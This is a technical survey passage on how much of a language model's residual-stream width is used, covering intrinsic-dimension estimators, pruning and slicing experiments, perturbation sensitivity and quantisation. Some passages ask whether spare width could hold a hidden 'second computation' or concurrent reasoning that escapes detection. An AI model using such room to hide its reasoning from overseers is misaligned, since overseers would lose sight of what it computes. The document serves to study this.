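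The available measurements also suggest that language models behave differently. On the same corpus, Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of 662 in Pythia-160M (width 768) and 2,327 in Pythia-2.8B (width 2,560), so the rank grew slightly faster than the width. One explanation is that modeling language can use more dimensions than either model has. Another is that effective rank, when computed from singular values, heavily weights faint variation, which may spread over any available width whether or not the model uses it.

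The control doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because its component counts exclude the weakest 5% or 20% of the variance. Computing both measures on both sets of models would help. For now, the truncation test on Llama favours the first explanation, since removing more than about 3% of the directions, starting with those of lowest variance, degraded the model beyond the test's limit.

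## Nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension

Estimates of intrinsic dimension give some of the lowest published figures for how much of its width a model uses, about 1% to 3%. They use distances between activation vectors instead of a variance spectrum, so a curved surface can get the same estimate as a flat one. In trained language models, the estimates are usually a few tens of dimensions or fewer, whether the residual stream is 768 or 4,096 numbers wide. Researchers disagree about what such a number measures, and it is a poor guide to how much of the width is free.

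### From two distances to a dimension

The method relies on how quickly volume grows with radius. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the length inside it on a line, quadruples the area on a plane, and multiplies the volume by 2^*D* in *D* dimensions. If the data points are evenly spread, the number within a radius *r* therefore grows as *r*^*D*.

TwoNN (two nearest neighbours), a method from 2017, applies this to the two points closest to each data point. Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be the distances to the first and second neighbours. Once we know *T*₂, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius *T*₂. A smaller ball with a fraction *u* of that radius has a fraction *u*^*D* of the volume, so this is the chance that the first neighbour lies inside it. The ratio ρ = *T*₂/*T*₁ exceeds a value *x* when *T*₁ is less than *T*₂/*x*, which gives

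$$P(\rho > x) = x^{-D} \quad (x \ge 1), \qquad P(\log \rho > s) = e^{-Ds} \quad (s \ge 0)$$

The second expression describes an exponential distribution with mean 1/*D*. With ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρₙ for the ratios at the *n* data points, the estimate is therefore the inverse of their average logarithm:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{n}{\log\rho_1 + \log\rho_2 + \dots + \log\rho_n}$$

A mean log ratio of 0.05 means that the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, and it gives an estimated dimension of 1/0.05 = 20.

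| Dimension | Mean log ratio | Typical extra distance to the second neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.024% |

The formula uses only ratios of distances, so multiplying every vector in a layer by ten does not change the result. Random error is small. With 10,000 independent points, the standard error is about 1% of the estimate, or 0.2 for an estimate of 20. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because the derivation assumes that the density is uniform out to the second neighbour and that the surface is nearly flat at that scale.

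### Wider neighbourhoods

The dimension of real data depends on the scale at which we measure it. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional at a scale of centimetres, three-dimensional at scales below its thickness, and three-dimensional again at larger scales if it is crumpled. Estimates based on each point's two nearest neighbours measure dimension at the smallest scale the sample allows, where noise can hide the underlying shape.

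GRIDE (generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), from 2022, compares more distant neighbours. It uses the ratio μ of the distance to the 2*k*-th neighbour to the distance to the *k*-th. The larger ball holds twice as many points, so it should have about twice the volume. This means that μ^*D* ≈ 2, or *D* ≈ log 2/log μ. If the 64th neighbour is typically 3.5% farther away than the 32nd, the dimension is again about 20. The full method finds the *D* that best fits the exact distribution of the ratios, which has the density

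$$f(\mu) = \frac{D}{B(k,k)}\;\mu^{-1-(2k-1)D}\,\left(\mu^D - 1\right)^{k-1}$$

where *B* is the beta function. At *k* = 1, this reduces to the TwoNN distribution.

Researchers usually compute the estimate for several values of *k*, such as 1, 2 and 4, and look for a range where it is roughly constant. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, chose this range by eye and most often settled on a *k* of about 32. Halving or doubling *k* made little difference to their results. An older method, the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), averages the log ratios of the distance to the *k*-th neighbour to the distance to each nearer neighbour. TwoNN is its simplest case.

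### Estimates from layer to layer

The first detailed layer profiles for large transformers came from models of proteins and images. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) averaged each sequence's vectors into one and applied TwoNN to the averages. In three protein models, the estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers, then fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers and rose again at the end. In three image models, it peaked at 25 to 32 and fell only to about 22. Larger models had higher peaks, but the low plateau in the protein models barely changed as the width grew from 480 to 2,560.

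Cheng and colleagues found a similar peak in five language models, all with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They took 20-token passages from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed corpus, in batches of 10,000, and applied GRIDE to the last-token vectors. The estimates were in the tens. In four models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

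Two controls suggest that the peak reflects something the models have learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each corpus, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys the sentences, the estimates stayed low at every layer. The peak was also absent in an untrained Pythia model and grew during training. They chose the neighbourhood scale separately for normal and shuffled text, which could have affected the first comparison. But for OPT on the novels they used the same scale for both, and the peak was still clearly higher on normal text.

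The peak also came earlier in models that predicted text better. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, the rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and the average prediction error was 0.65. The peak's height correlated more weakly with prediction error (−0.46, *p* = 0.09). The sample includes only five models, and OPT's peak is much later than the others, so OPT may account for much of the first correlation.

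Cheng and colleagues then trained small classifiers on each layer's activations. Classifiers that detected swapped or out-of-place words reached about their best accuracy within the peak, while those that recovered sentence length became much less accurate there. In the protein and image models, by contrast, the layers after the peak had the most useful information about meaning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because the earlier study averaged over positions and tested for meaning differently.

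Estimates for multiple-choice questions are also low. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* measured 28 models with widths from 768 to 4,096 and found that most estimates were between 5 and 37. Across layers, the estimates rose and fell most clearly in the MLP outputs, before the model adds them to the stream. Estimates for the residual stream itself changed more smoothly. On many tasks, the peak came just before the layer where a direct readout of the stream began to give correct answers. The paper treats this as a correlation. The pattern did not hold, for example, in larger Pythia models doing arithmetic, where accuracy began to rise after the estimate reached a low point.

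The estimate can also change when the width stays the same. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B 9,181 exam questions and applied GRIDE to the last token. The estimate peaked near layer 16. The peak was 14 when the prompt contained only the question and 16.5 when it also contained five solved examples. After fine-tuning on similar questions, the peak was 21 without any examples. The first two figures come from the same weights, so the difference between them cannot reflect a change in the stream's capacity.

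The 1% to 3% figure comes from *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026), which applied TwoNN to six smaller models run on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Width | Peak TwoNN estimate | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5% |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3% |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0% |
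| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1% |

The peaks differ by less than three dimensions, although the widest models are 2.7 times as wide as the narrowest. The percentages fall mainly because the peaks are divided by a larger width, so they are weak evidence that wider models leave more of their width unused. If the method always returned about 20 for language, the percentage would fall with width however much of it the model used. Cheng and colleagues found some growth in intrinsic dimension with size in Pythia models of width 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120, but it was not proportional to the width.

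### How far the estimates fall short

Nearest-neighbour methods underestimate high dimensions, and the error grows with the dimension. To see why, suppose 5,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. A smaller ball at the centre must have a radius of 5,000^(−1/*D*) to contain one point on average. This radius is 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.65 in 20 and 0.92 in 100. In 100 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is therefore almost as far away as the edge.

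Most points in a high-dimensional ball are close to its edge, so their neighbourhoods extend into the empty space outside. The number of neighbours within distance *r* therefore grows more slowly than *r*^*D*, where *D* is the ball's dimension, and the estimate is too low. More data hardly helps, because halving the distance to the nearest neighbour in 100 dimensions takes 2^100 (about 10^30) times as many points.

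*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) tests TwoNN and the MLE on samples of 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. Both methods underestimated the dimension, and by more as the true dimension rose. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a wider space barely changed the estimates. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) similarly tests estimators on a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud with 15,000 reference points. The MLE's estimates were again far too low, while two methods that use angles and pairwise distances were badly wrong mainly in very small neighbourhoods. On real activations, the three methods gave different estimates for the same vectors, and the MLE's were the lowest.

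This bias is severe, but it is too small to explain an estimate of 20 if the activations filled the whole stream evenly. For a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all 4,096 directions, the distribution of distances implies a TwoNN estimate of about 400 from 10,000 points. Mabrok used only about 1,800 vectors per layer, but a cloud of that size spread evenly over 768 dimensions would still give about 150. The measured values are far below both figures. An estimate of 20 is therefore good evidence that the activations are not spread evenly over the whole width, although uneven variance, clusters or curvature could be the cause.

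### Can the dimension rise with depth?

Many researchers accept the bias and treat the estimates as lower bounds, relying only on comparisons between layers. Schulte and Rügamer argue that even these comparisons fail. They define dimension at a point *x* by how the share of the data within a small radius, written as the measure of a ball *B*(*x*, *r*), shrinks with that radius:

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

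A Lipschitz map stretches distances by at most a fixed factor *L*, so it sends every point within *r* of *x* to within *Lr* of the image of *x*. The ball of radius *Lr* around the image therefore contains at least as much of the data as the original ball. Replacing *r* with *Lr* adds only a constant to log *r*, and that constant becomes negligible as *r* approaches zero, so the dimension at the image cannot be higher than *d*(*x*). The usual parts of a neural network are Lipschitz maps, including attention if its inputs are bounded. True dimension therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next, yet the estimates do rise in the early layers of nearly every network measured.

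The proof is correct, but it compares a layer's whole input with its whole output, so it does not apply to the usual measurements on language models. For a transformer, the whole input is the set of vectors at all positions, and most studies measure only the vector at the last position. Attention can copy information from earlier positions into that vector and raise its dimension without raising the dimension of the whole set.

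Suppose the first token's vector varies along one direction and the last token's vector varies independently along another. The two vectors together have two dimensions, and the last token's vector has one. If attention adds the first token's value to the last token along a new direction, the last token's vector has two dimensions, and the two vectors together still have two.

The exam questions show how large this effect can be. Prompts that share a template normally end with the same token, so the last token's initial vectors are identical across prompts and their intrinsic dimension is zero. All later variation has to come from earlier positions. Doimo and colleagues measured a dimension of 2.5 after the first attention block and 14 at the peak, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a rise. Schulte and Rügamer note that the last state depends on all earlier positions, but they still treat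 the rise in language models as a contradiction.

The objection is stronger for convolutional image networks, where researchers measure a layer's full output. Even there, the theorem concerns dimension in the limit of zero distance, while the estimators measure it at the distance between neighbouring samples. Suppose we scatter 100 points over a ribbon one metre long and one millimetre wide. The points are about a centimetre apart, so the estimate is close to one. If we stretch the width to one metre, the estimate rises to about two. The ribbon is two-dimensional before and after, and the stretching is a Lipschitz map, but the change in the estimate reflects a real change in shape. A network layer that amplifies directions in which the data vary little raises the estimate in the same way.

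Schulte and Rügamer also show that the strict mathematical dimension of a language model's activations is zero. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts of finite length form a countable set, and so do the vectors they produce. Any countable set has dimension zero under the paper's definition. This result has little bearing on capacity, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 sequences of 20 tokens, and a set that large can approximate a shape of many dimensions at any scale we could sample.

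The theorem and the counting argument both show that nearest-neighbour methods do not measure dimension in the strict sense. The estimates may still describe the shape of the data at the scale of the sample, which may be more useful. Later layers compute with finite precision and interference, so they cannot use structure at infinitely small scales.

### What drives the estimates

To find out what the estimates follow, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The distances between neighbours grew with depth, in step with the lengths of the vectors. The width of the residual stream could not explain the rise because it is the same at every layer. Nor could the average cosine between prompts, which stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

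They suggest that this growth pushes the ratios towards one and so raises the estimate. This happens only if the near and far neighbours move away by similar absolute amounts. If all the distances grow by the same percentage, the ratios do not change. Longer vectors alone therefore cannot explain the higher estimate, and the layers must also change the shape of the cloud.

The entropy of the variance spectrum, which is the logarithm of the entropy rank on variances, is a better candidate. It rose and fell across the layers much as the GRIDE estimate did in all three models, and also in several image models. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates mostly reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. This would explain why an estimate can rise with depth, since a layer can easily make an uneven spectrum more even.

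The evidence for this is that the curves look similar, and other results count against a general rule. *Time in the Residual Stream* found that spectral and nearest-neighbour measures moved in opposite directions in most of its models. Their values can also differ greatly. Spectral measures describe the whole cloud of points, while nearest-neighbour measures describe only the surroundings of each point, so the two match only when every part of the cloud has a similar shape.

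### The effect of vocabulary

In language models, the whole cloud and its parts differ partly because vectors for the same word cluster together. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, tested how this affects the estimates. They built 11 datasets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each passage ending in a noun. In the first dataset every passage ended in the same noun, in the last every passage ended in a different one, and the others were in between. They applied GRIDE to the vectors of the final nouns at every layer of Qwen3-8B.

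Let *K* be the rank of the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares. If a dataset has *V* different nouns, each appears 10,000/*V* times. When *K* is smaller than that number, both neighbours can be other uses of the same noun, and the estimate describes how one word's vector varies with context. Otherwise, the farther neighbour must be a different noun. The change should therefore occur at

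$$V = \frac{10{,}000}{K}$$

which is 625 nouns for *K* = 16, 78 for *K* = 128 and about 20 for *K* = 512. When *K* reaches twice the number of uses per noun, both neighbours must be different words, and the estimate describes how the vocabulary as a whole is arranged.

The formula, which has no free parameters, correctly predicted the point where the estimates changed at all six scales, from 16 to 512. Its predictions also held with the MLE, with a mix of nouns, verbs and other words, and in seven more models with up to 12 billion parameters. Below that point, adding nouns lowered the estimate because each noun had fewer examples. Above it, adding nouns raised the estimate until it levelled off.

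Osman and colleagues also checked that uses of the same noun cluster together. In early and middle layers, nearly all of a vector's closest neighbours were uses of the same noun. In the last layers, this share fell to between 20% and 40% for the most varied datasets, which is still hundreds of times higher than chance.

The effect can make a comparison of nouns and prepositions misleading. In ordinary text, nouns had clearly higher estimates than prepositions at nearly every layer. This does not necessarily mean that the model uses more dimensions for nouns' richer meanings, because the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 10,000 passages for each class, each noun appeared about four times on average and each preposition about 230 times. At *K* = 128, the estimate for nouns was therefore based mostly on comparisons between different words,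 and the estimate for prepositions mostly on comparisons between uses of the same word.

When Osman and colleagues limited both classes to 25 words with 400 examples each, the order reversed and prepositions had the higher estimates. Both results are correct, but only the second compares classes of equal size.

Earlier studies measured layer profiles in both situations. The exam-question prompts all end with the same token, so all neighbours are uses of one word. The passages used by Cheng and colleagues end at arbitrary words. Several hundred of the 10,000 would end in "the", enough for the nearest neighbours of each to be other uses of "the", while most nouns would appear only a few times. Their single estimate for each layer averages over these cases.

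The mid-layer peak does not seem to depend on this mixture, because Osman and colleagues found it on both sides of the change. Shuffling a corpus keeps its word frequencies, so vocabulary does not easily explain why the peak shrinks on shuffled text. A second, sharper peak in the last layers is more doubtful. It appeared only in datasets close to the change, and Osman and colleagues attribute it to clusters of the same word breaking up late in the network. Cheng and colleagues reported a late peak in all five of their models, smaller than the first in every model except OLMo-7B. Part of this late peak could have the same cause.

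The estimate varies with the text's grammar as well as its vocabulary. Domenichelli and colleagues estimated a separate dimension around each of 2,000 short excerpts, using one of the angle-based methods. In the middle layers of three models, simple grammatical counts explained 44% to 55% of the variation between excerpts. Technical prose with many common nouns and long words tended to have low estimates, while narrative prose with many pronouns and verbs tended to have high ones. A model's average estimate therefore depends partly on the mix of genres in the sample.

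### What an estimate of 20 says about the width

An estimate of 20 means that the number of samples around a vector grows with distance as it would in a flat 20-dimensional space, at distances similar to those between neighbouring samples. These 20 dimensions can differ from one vector to another, so the whole set of activations can span more than 20 directions.

Suppose a model has 200 topics, each with its own 20 directions, and all 4,000 directions are perpendicular. If the topics are far enough apart, the nearest neighbours of any vector belong to the same topic, and with enough samples the estimate is about 20. In a residual stream of width 4,096, however, the activations span 98% of the dimensions. If all the topics used the same 20 directions, the estimate would still be about 20, but the activations would vary along only 0.5% of the dimensions, apart from the differences between the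 topics' average vectors. The estimate does not distinguish between these two cases, although they leave very different numbers of directions unused.

The estimate is also insensitive to faint directions. Suppose a Gaussian cloud has variance 1 in 20 directions and variance 0.0001 in each of the other 4,076. In a sample of 10,000 points, the strong directions contribute about 10 to the squared distance between a point and its nearest neighbour. The faint directions add about 0.8 to every squared distance. This moves the ratios slightly closer to one and raises the estimate by about 8%, so more than 4,000 directions add fewer than two dimensions. Later layers may still depend on directions like these. In the truncation test, Llama-3.1-8B needed about 97% of the directions to keep its loss close to normal.

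Low nearest-neighbour estimates are therefore compatible with the high effective ranks that Wang and colleagues measured. Dividing an estimate of 20 by the width of the residual stream does not give the share of dimensions in use, so the remaining 97% to 99% may not be free.

The estimates show that nearby activations differ along far fewer dimensions than the residual stream has. That could leave room for a second computation on any one token, but the estimates, like other measurements of activations, don't show which directions the later layers read.

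A low estimate also would not rule out a second computation. Anything identical in all the sampled vectors cancels out when we subtract one from another. If a second computation produced the same intermediate results on every prompt in the sample, it could take up many directions without changing the estimate.

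## Experiments that remove directions or precision from trained models

Researchers can test whether a model needs a direction of its residual stream by deleting the direction and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Some older models lose almost a third of their width this way with little damage, but newer models get noticeably worse after losing a tenth.

### Why variance is a poor guide to use

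The damage from deleting a direction depends on how much the activations vary along it and on how strongly later layers respond to it. If the activations average zero along the direction and have variance λ, deleting it changes the model's output by roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,h$$

The damage here is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the original ones. The sensitivity *h* is the curvature of that divergence, or how fast it grows as the activations move along the direction. Deleting a direction with variance 100 and sensitivity 0.0001 causes 0.005 nats of damage. Deleting one with variance 0.01 and sensitivity 10 causes 0.05 nats, ten times as much, although it has one ten-thousandth of the variance.

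*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 directions hold 90% of the variance after an early block, but keeping only those two ruins the model's predictions. Sensitivity was about equal across all 768 dimensions. In Mistral, the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by 4% with the 128 that best predicted a later layer's output, compared with about 3% for two random sets of that size.

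*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that moving GPT-2's final-layer activations along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output only about a fifth as much as moving them along eight random ones. In the other models tested, however, the highest-variance directions were roughly the ones that affected the output most. Even so, keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions raised Pythia's perplexity to 276.

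### Slicing a model to a narrower stream

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, removed directions throughout a model and made its weight matrices smaller to match. Their method relies on the fact that rotating a vector doesn't change its length. If *Q* is a rotation matrix and norm() rescales a vector to a standard length, then

$$\text{norm}(xQ)\,Q^\top = \text{norm}(x)$$

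This is why rotating the stream and its matrices together leaves the model's output unchanged. The procedure has five steps:

1. Move the learned scales of each normalisation step into the neighbouring weight matrices, so that only the rescaling is left.
2. Run sample text through the model and find the principal directions of the normalised vectors at each block.
3. Rotate the matrices so that the stream's coordinates are these directions, strongest first.
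4. Delete the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the matrices.
5. Add a small matrix between blocks to convert from one block's directions to the next block's, because the blocks have different principal directions.

SliceGPT finds its directions from normalised vectors, which keeps a few tokens with enormous vectors from determining them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single direction in Pythia-160M held up to 93% of the variance in the middle layers, compared with 4% to 5% in untrained copies. The final normalisation reduced the strongest direction's share from 64% to 6%. SliceGPT also doesn't subtract the mean before finding the directions, so it is less likely to delete a constant that later layers depend on.

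The rotation is essential. When Ashkboos and colleagues deleted the columns with the smallest values without rotating first, perplexity rose into the thousands after just a few deletions.

The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after slicing. The last row comes from *IrekoGPT* (Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026), which ran SliceGPT on newer models.

| Model | Full width | 10% removed | 20% removed | 25% removed | 30% removed |
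|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 9.33 | 9.43 | 9.57 | 9.68 | 9.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.25 | 4.60 | 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.89 | 6.64 | 7.24 | 8.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 8.05 | 11.29 | 13.73 | 19.41 |

Removing 30% of the width raises perplexity by 6% in OPT-66B and triples it in Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in procedure explain little of the gap, because Moriello and colleagues nearly reproduced the original result for Llama-2-7B (a perplexity of 6.82 with 20% of the width removed). Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same width, 4,096, but Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on far more text, which may have led it to use the weak directions more fully.

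The newer model is also harder to compress in other ways. *A3* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the stream at full width and trimmed the inner dimensions of the attention and MLP blocks. Removing 20% of the parameters this way raised perplexity from 5.5 to 7.2 in Llama-2-7B and from 6.3 to 11.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The slicing results may therefore reflect how fully the whole model is used, rather than a shortage of room specific to the stream.

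On five multiple-choice tests, removing 25% of the width left OPT-66B with 99% of its original accuracy, Llama-2-70B with 96% and the smaller Phi-2 with 87%. Brief fine-tuning raised Llama-2-70B to 99% and Phi-2 to 90%. Small errors matter less on these tests, because the model only has to rank the right answer above a few others. When Llama-3.1-8B Instruct has to write out solutions to school mathematics problems, removing 10% of the width lowers its accuracy from 85.3% to 80.3%. It also lowers the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction from 74.5% to 63.4%.

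### Choosing directions by their effect on the output

The mathematics and instruction-following results come from Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, who developed a better way to choose directions. SliceGPT deletes the directions with the smallest average squared activation. Thrash and colleagues also estimate the sensitivity *h* of the output to each direction, and look for directions where the product of the two is small. For a set of deleted directions *U*, they try to minimise

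$$\text{Tr}\left(U^\top C U \; U^\top H U\right)$$

where *C* contains the average squared activations and *H* the sensitivities. With one direction, this is the product λ*h* from the damage formula, and they can find the exact minimum. With many, they minimise an upper bound.

With 30% removed, Llama-3.2-3B Instruct had a perplexity of 30.1 with the new method and 57.2 with SliceGPT, compared with 11.8 for the intact model. Average accuracy was 49.4% with the new method, 47.4% with SliceGPT and 60.6% for the intact model. Better selection avoids much of the damage, but removing just 10% of the stream in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct still changed the output by 0.40 nats, down from 0.75.

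Improving on Thrash and colleagues' method may be possible, because it ignores interactions between tokens and between layers and uses one average sensitivity for all tokens. *DOTResize* (2025) gives another reason to expect progress. It merges similar coordinates after the rotation instead of deleting the weakest, and at a 30% reduction its perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B was almost 3 points lower than SliceGPT's. SliceGPT minimizes the squared error of the reconstructed activations, so DOTResize did less harm despite a larger squared error.

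### Most tokens in a small subspace

Slicing removes the same directions for every token. Thomas (2026), in *Gated Subspace Inference for Transformer Acceleration*, decides token by token whether a layer can ignore the weak directions. The method splits each vector *x* into its projection onto the *k* strongest directions, the columns of *V*, and a remainder *r*. A weight matrix *W* then acts on the two parts separately:

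$$Wx = (WV)(V^\top x) + Wr$$

The first term takes little compute because *WV* is a small matrix that the computer can calculate in advance. If the remainder's length is below a set fraction of the vector's length, a gate skips the second term. Otherwise the layer uses the full matrix. The residual stream keeps its full width throughout.

The table gives results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and a width of 4,096.

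| Directions kept (*k*) | Threshold | Tokens handled in the subspace | Perplexity relative to the original | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5% | 2.0% | 0.999 | 100% |
| 128 | 5% | 21.1% | 0.999 | 99% |
| 128 | 10% | 63.6% | 1.002 | 99% |
| 256 | 5% | 77.2% | 0.997 | 99% |
| 256 | 10% | 99.8% | 0.991 | 99% |

Without the gate, dropping every remainder did no measurable harm at 256 directions, but it raised perplexity by 52% at 128 directions and by a factor of 564 at 64. The remainder at 128 directions typically held only about 3% of a vector's squared length, so the model depends on small components outside the main subspace.

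The evidence for that last result, which would suggest that GPT-J needs only 6% of its width, is weak. All the experiments used a single 512-token text, which can span at most 512 directions. The text must also have been extremely predictable, because the original perplexity was 1.73 for both GPT-J and the much smaller GPT-2, which normally scores around 30. The test without the gate also seems to mix two texts, because its figures for up to 128 directions imply an original perplexity of 9.3, while those for 256 directions imply 1.7.

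The share of tokens that pass the gate is also uncertain. In a separate measurement in the same paper, with 256 directions and a 10% threshold, only 53% of tokens pass at layer 15, which is incompatible with 99.8% across all layers. Thomas concludes that the remaining weights correspond to directions the input doesn't use. This may be true of one short text, but another text could need a different subspace. The gate also skips a calculation that the original model always performs, so the original model's layers would receive anything a second computation wrote into the remainder.

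### Directions around the predicted token

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* divides the stream according to the token the model is about to predict. It first sets aside the direction that the unembedding assigns to that token. It then splits the rest into the few directions along which prompts differ most (the leading part), the next few (the second part), and a remainder that spans thousands of dimensions.

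The ten instruction-tuned models have widths from 2,880 to 8,192. On prompts with one-word answers, the participation ratio averaged 4.0 in the leading part and 10.5 in the second part, and neither grew with width. In the remainder, the ratio ranged from 33 to 65 and was lower in the two widest models (36 and 43) than in the two narrowest (48 and 65). The paper concludes that wider models have more dimensions available but do not use more of them.

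The prompts alone could produce this pattern. They consist of 14 questions, each in 16 versions that combine four yes-or-no changes, such as paraphrasing the question or adding clutter. If each change shifts the stream by a fixed vector, the four changes span four directions. Fourteen questions can differ along at most 13 directions. The measured values of 4.0 and 10.5 are close to these numbers, and the paper links the leading part to wording and the second part to the question. A model could use many more dimensions on varied text, and this test would not show it.

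The researchers had the models continue story openings. At every generation step, they applied a fixed random rotation within one part of the activation space, about 70% of the way through the network. This rotation changes the activations' direction but not their length.

| Part rotated | Average number of unchanged tokens | Outputs that changed at the first token | Outputs that became a different kind of response |
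|---|---|---|---|
| Leading part (12 directions) | 1.2 | 64% | 42% |
| Second part (16 directions) | 5.6 | 28% | 9% |
| Strongest 33–51 directions of the remainder | 6.5 | 23% | 6.5% |

Rotating the leading part often turned a story into something else, such as writing advice. Rotating either of the other sets usually left it a story with different content. Rotating a random set of 12 directions changed the kind of response only 1.5% of the time. The directions that vary most across prompts therefore have the most immediate effect on the next token. Weaker directions carry information the model uses several tokens later, so a test that measured only the next token would miss part of their role.

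The researchers tested the remainder as a whole by scrambling its coordinates once, at an early layer. This changed the next-token probabilities by 2.8 nats, over 50 times as much as rotating the leading part at the same layer. Halving the remainder's length changed them by only 0.05 nats. The researchers infer that the remainder carries its information in its direction.

Both results may have simpler explanations. Most of the average vector over all prompts lies in the remainder, so scrambling also destroys a constant component that later layers may rely on. If the remainder makes up most of the vector's length, the next normalisation largely undoes the halving.

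A third test avoids both problems by replacing the remainder with its value from the previous generation step, which keeps the constant and gives the later layers a realistic vector. In all ten models, every output diverged by the second token. The remainder must therefore carry current information about the text, although this test doesn't show how many of its thousands of directions carry it.

### Which disturbances reach the output

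Researchers can also change the stream slightly, rather than delete a direction, and track the effect through the later layers. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of responses to tiny changes, for every layer. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect of a tiny change at the first layer on the final stream. They computed an effective rank from the squared singular values of the product.

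For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank of the full product was 6.7, so the researchers conclude that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive from end to end. The last layer alone had a rank of about 436. Training causes this collapse in rank. In OLMo 3 7B, the rank of the full product was about 326 before training and 42 after.

However, "survive" is too strong, because the measured rank can be low even when no direction is lost. If a network amplified seven directions a hundredfold and left the other 4,089 unchanged, the same formula would give a rank of about 12. The measure shows that the network responds far more strongly to a few directions than to the rest, which is compatible with the earlier truncation test, where Llama needed nearly all directions.

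The calculation also passes each token through the layers alone, so it leaves out any effect that one position has on another through attention.

Concurrent reasoning would be harder to hide in a model that strongly amplifies a few directions. In the example, only 0.2% of a random disturbance's squared length lies in the seven sensitive directions, but their amplification makes the disturbance about four times as long by the end. A second computation would have to avoid those directions very precisely to keep its effect on the output small.

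The effect of a disturbance also depends on its size. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) added random noise to the stream of Llama-2-7B. Noise of 1% of the stream's length grew when added in an early layer but shrank when added in a middle or late one. Noise of 0.01% accumulated instead, which the paper attributes to the layers acting almost linearly on very small changes.

The apparent accumulation in the Llama-2 experiment could partly be rounding error, if that experiment used 16-bit arithmetic. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that disturbances in a language model grew in proportion to their initial size, except when they started so small that 16-bit rounding set a floor. Most activations in that study were between 0.5 and 1, where neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so a disturbance of 0.01% is smaller than the gap.

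### Numerical precision

Rounding is also a test of use in its own right. Instead of deleting directions, researchers can store each coordinate with fewer bits and see when the model's predictions suffer. Rounding to *b* bits divides the range of values into 2^*b* equal steps, and the error behaves like random noise spread over all directions. If the coordinates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the range extends 4σ either way, the noise has a standard deviation of

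$$\frac{8\sigma}{2^b\sqrt{12}} \approx \frac{2.3\,\sigma}{2^b}$$

At 8 bits, the rounding error is 0.9% of σ, about the size of the noise that shrank in the middle and late layers of Llama-2-7B. That experiment suggests the stream could tolerate 8-bit rounding at a single one of those layers. It is weaker evidence about rounding at every layer, because errors introduced in early layers grew and repeated errors can add up. Even an error that shrinks can change a prediction.

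Outliers make rounding much harder to do accurately. An 8-bit scale that covers Llama-2-7B's massive activation of 2,622 has steps of about 20, so values with magnitude below 10 round to zero, which erases nearly everything else in the token's vector. Typical values are about 0.2, and representing them with steps of 0.02 on the same scale would take 18 bits. Low-precision systems therefore often give each token its own scale or store the outlier coordinates separately at higher precision.

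Rotation also helps. Spreading a value of 2,622 evenly over 4,096 coordinates leaves 41 in each, which makes the 8-bit steps 64 times finer. The new step size of 0.3 is still coarse for that token. The number of bits a model needs therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates, unlike the variance spectrum.

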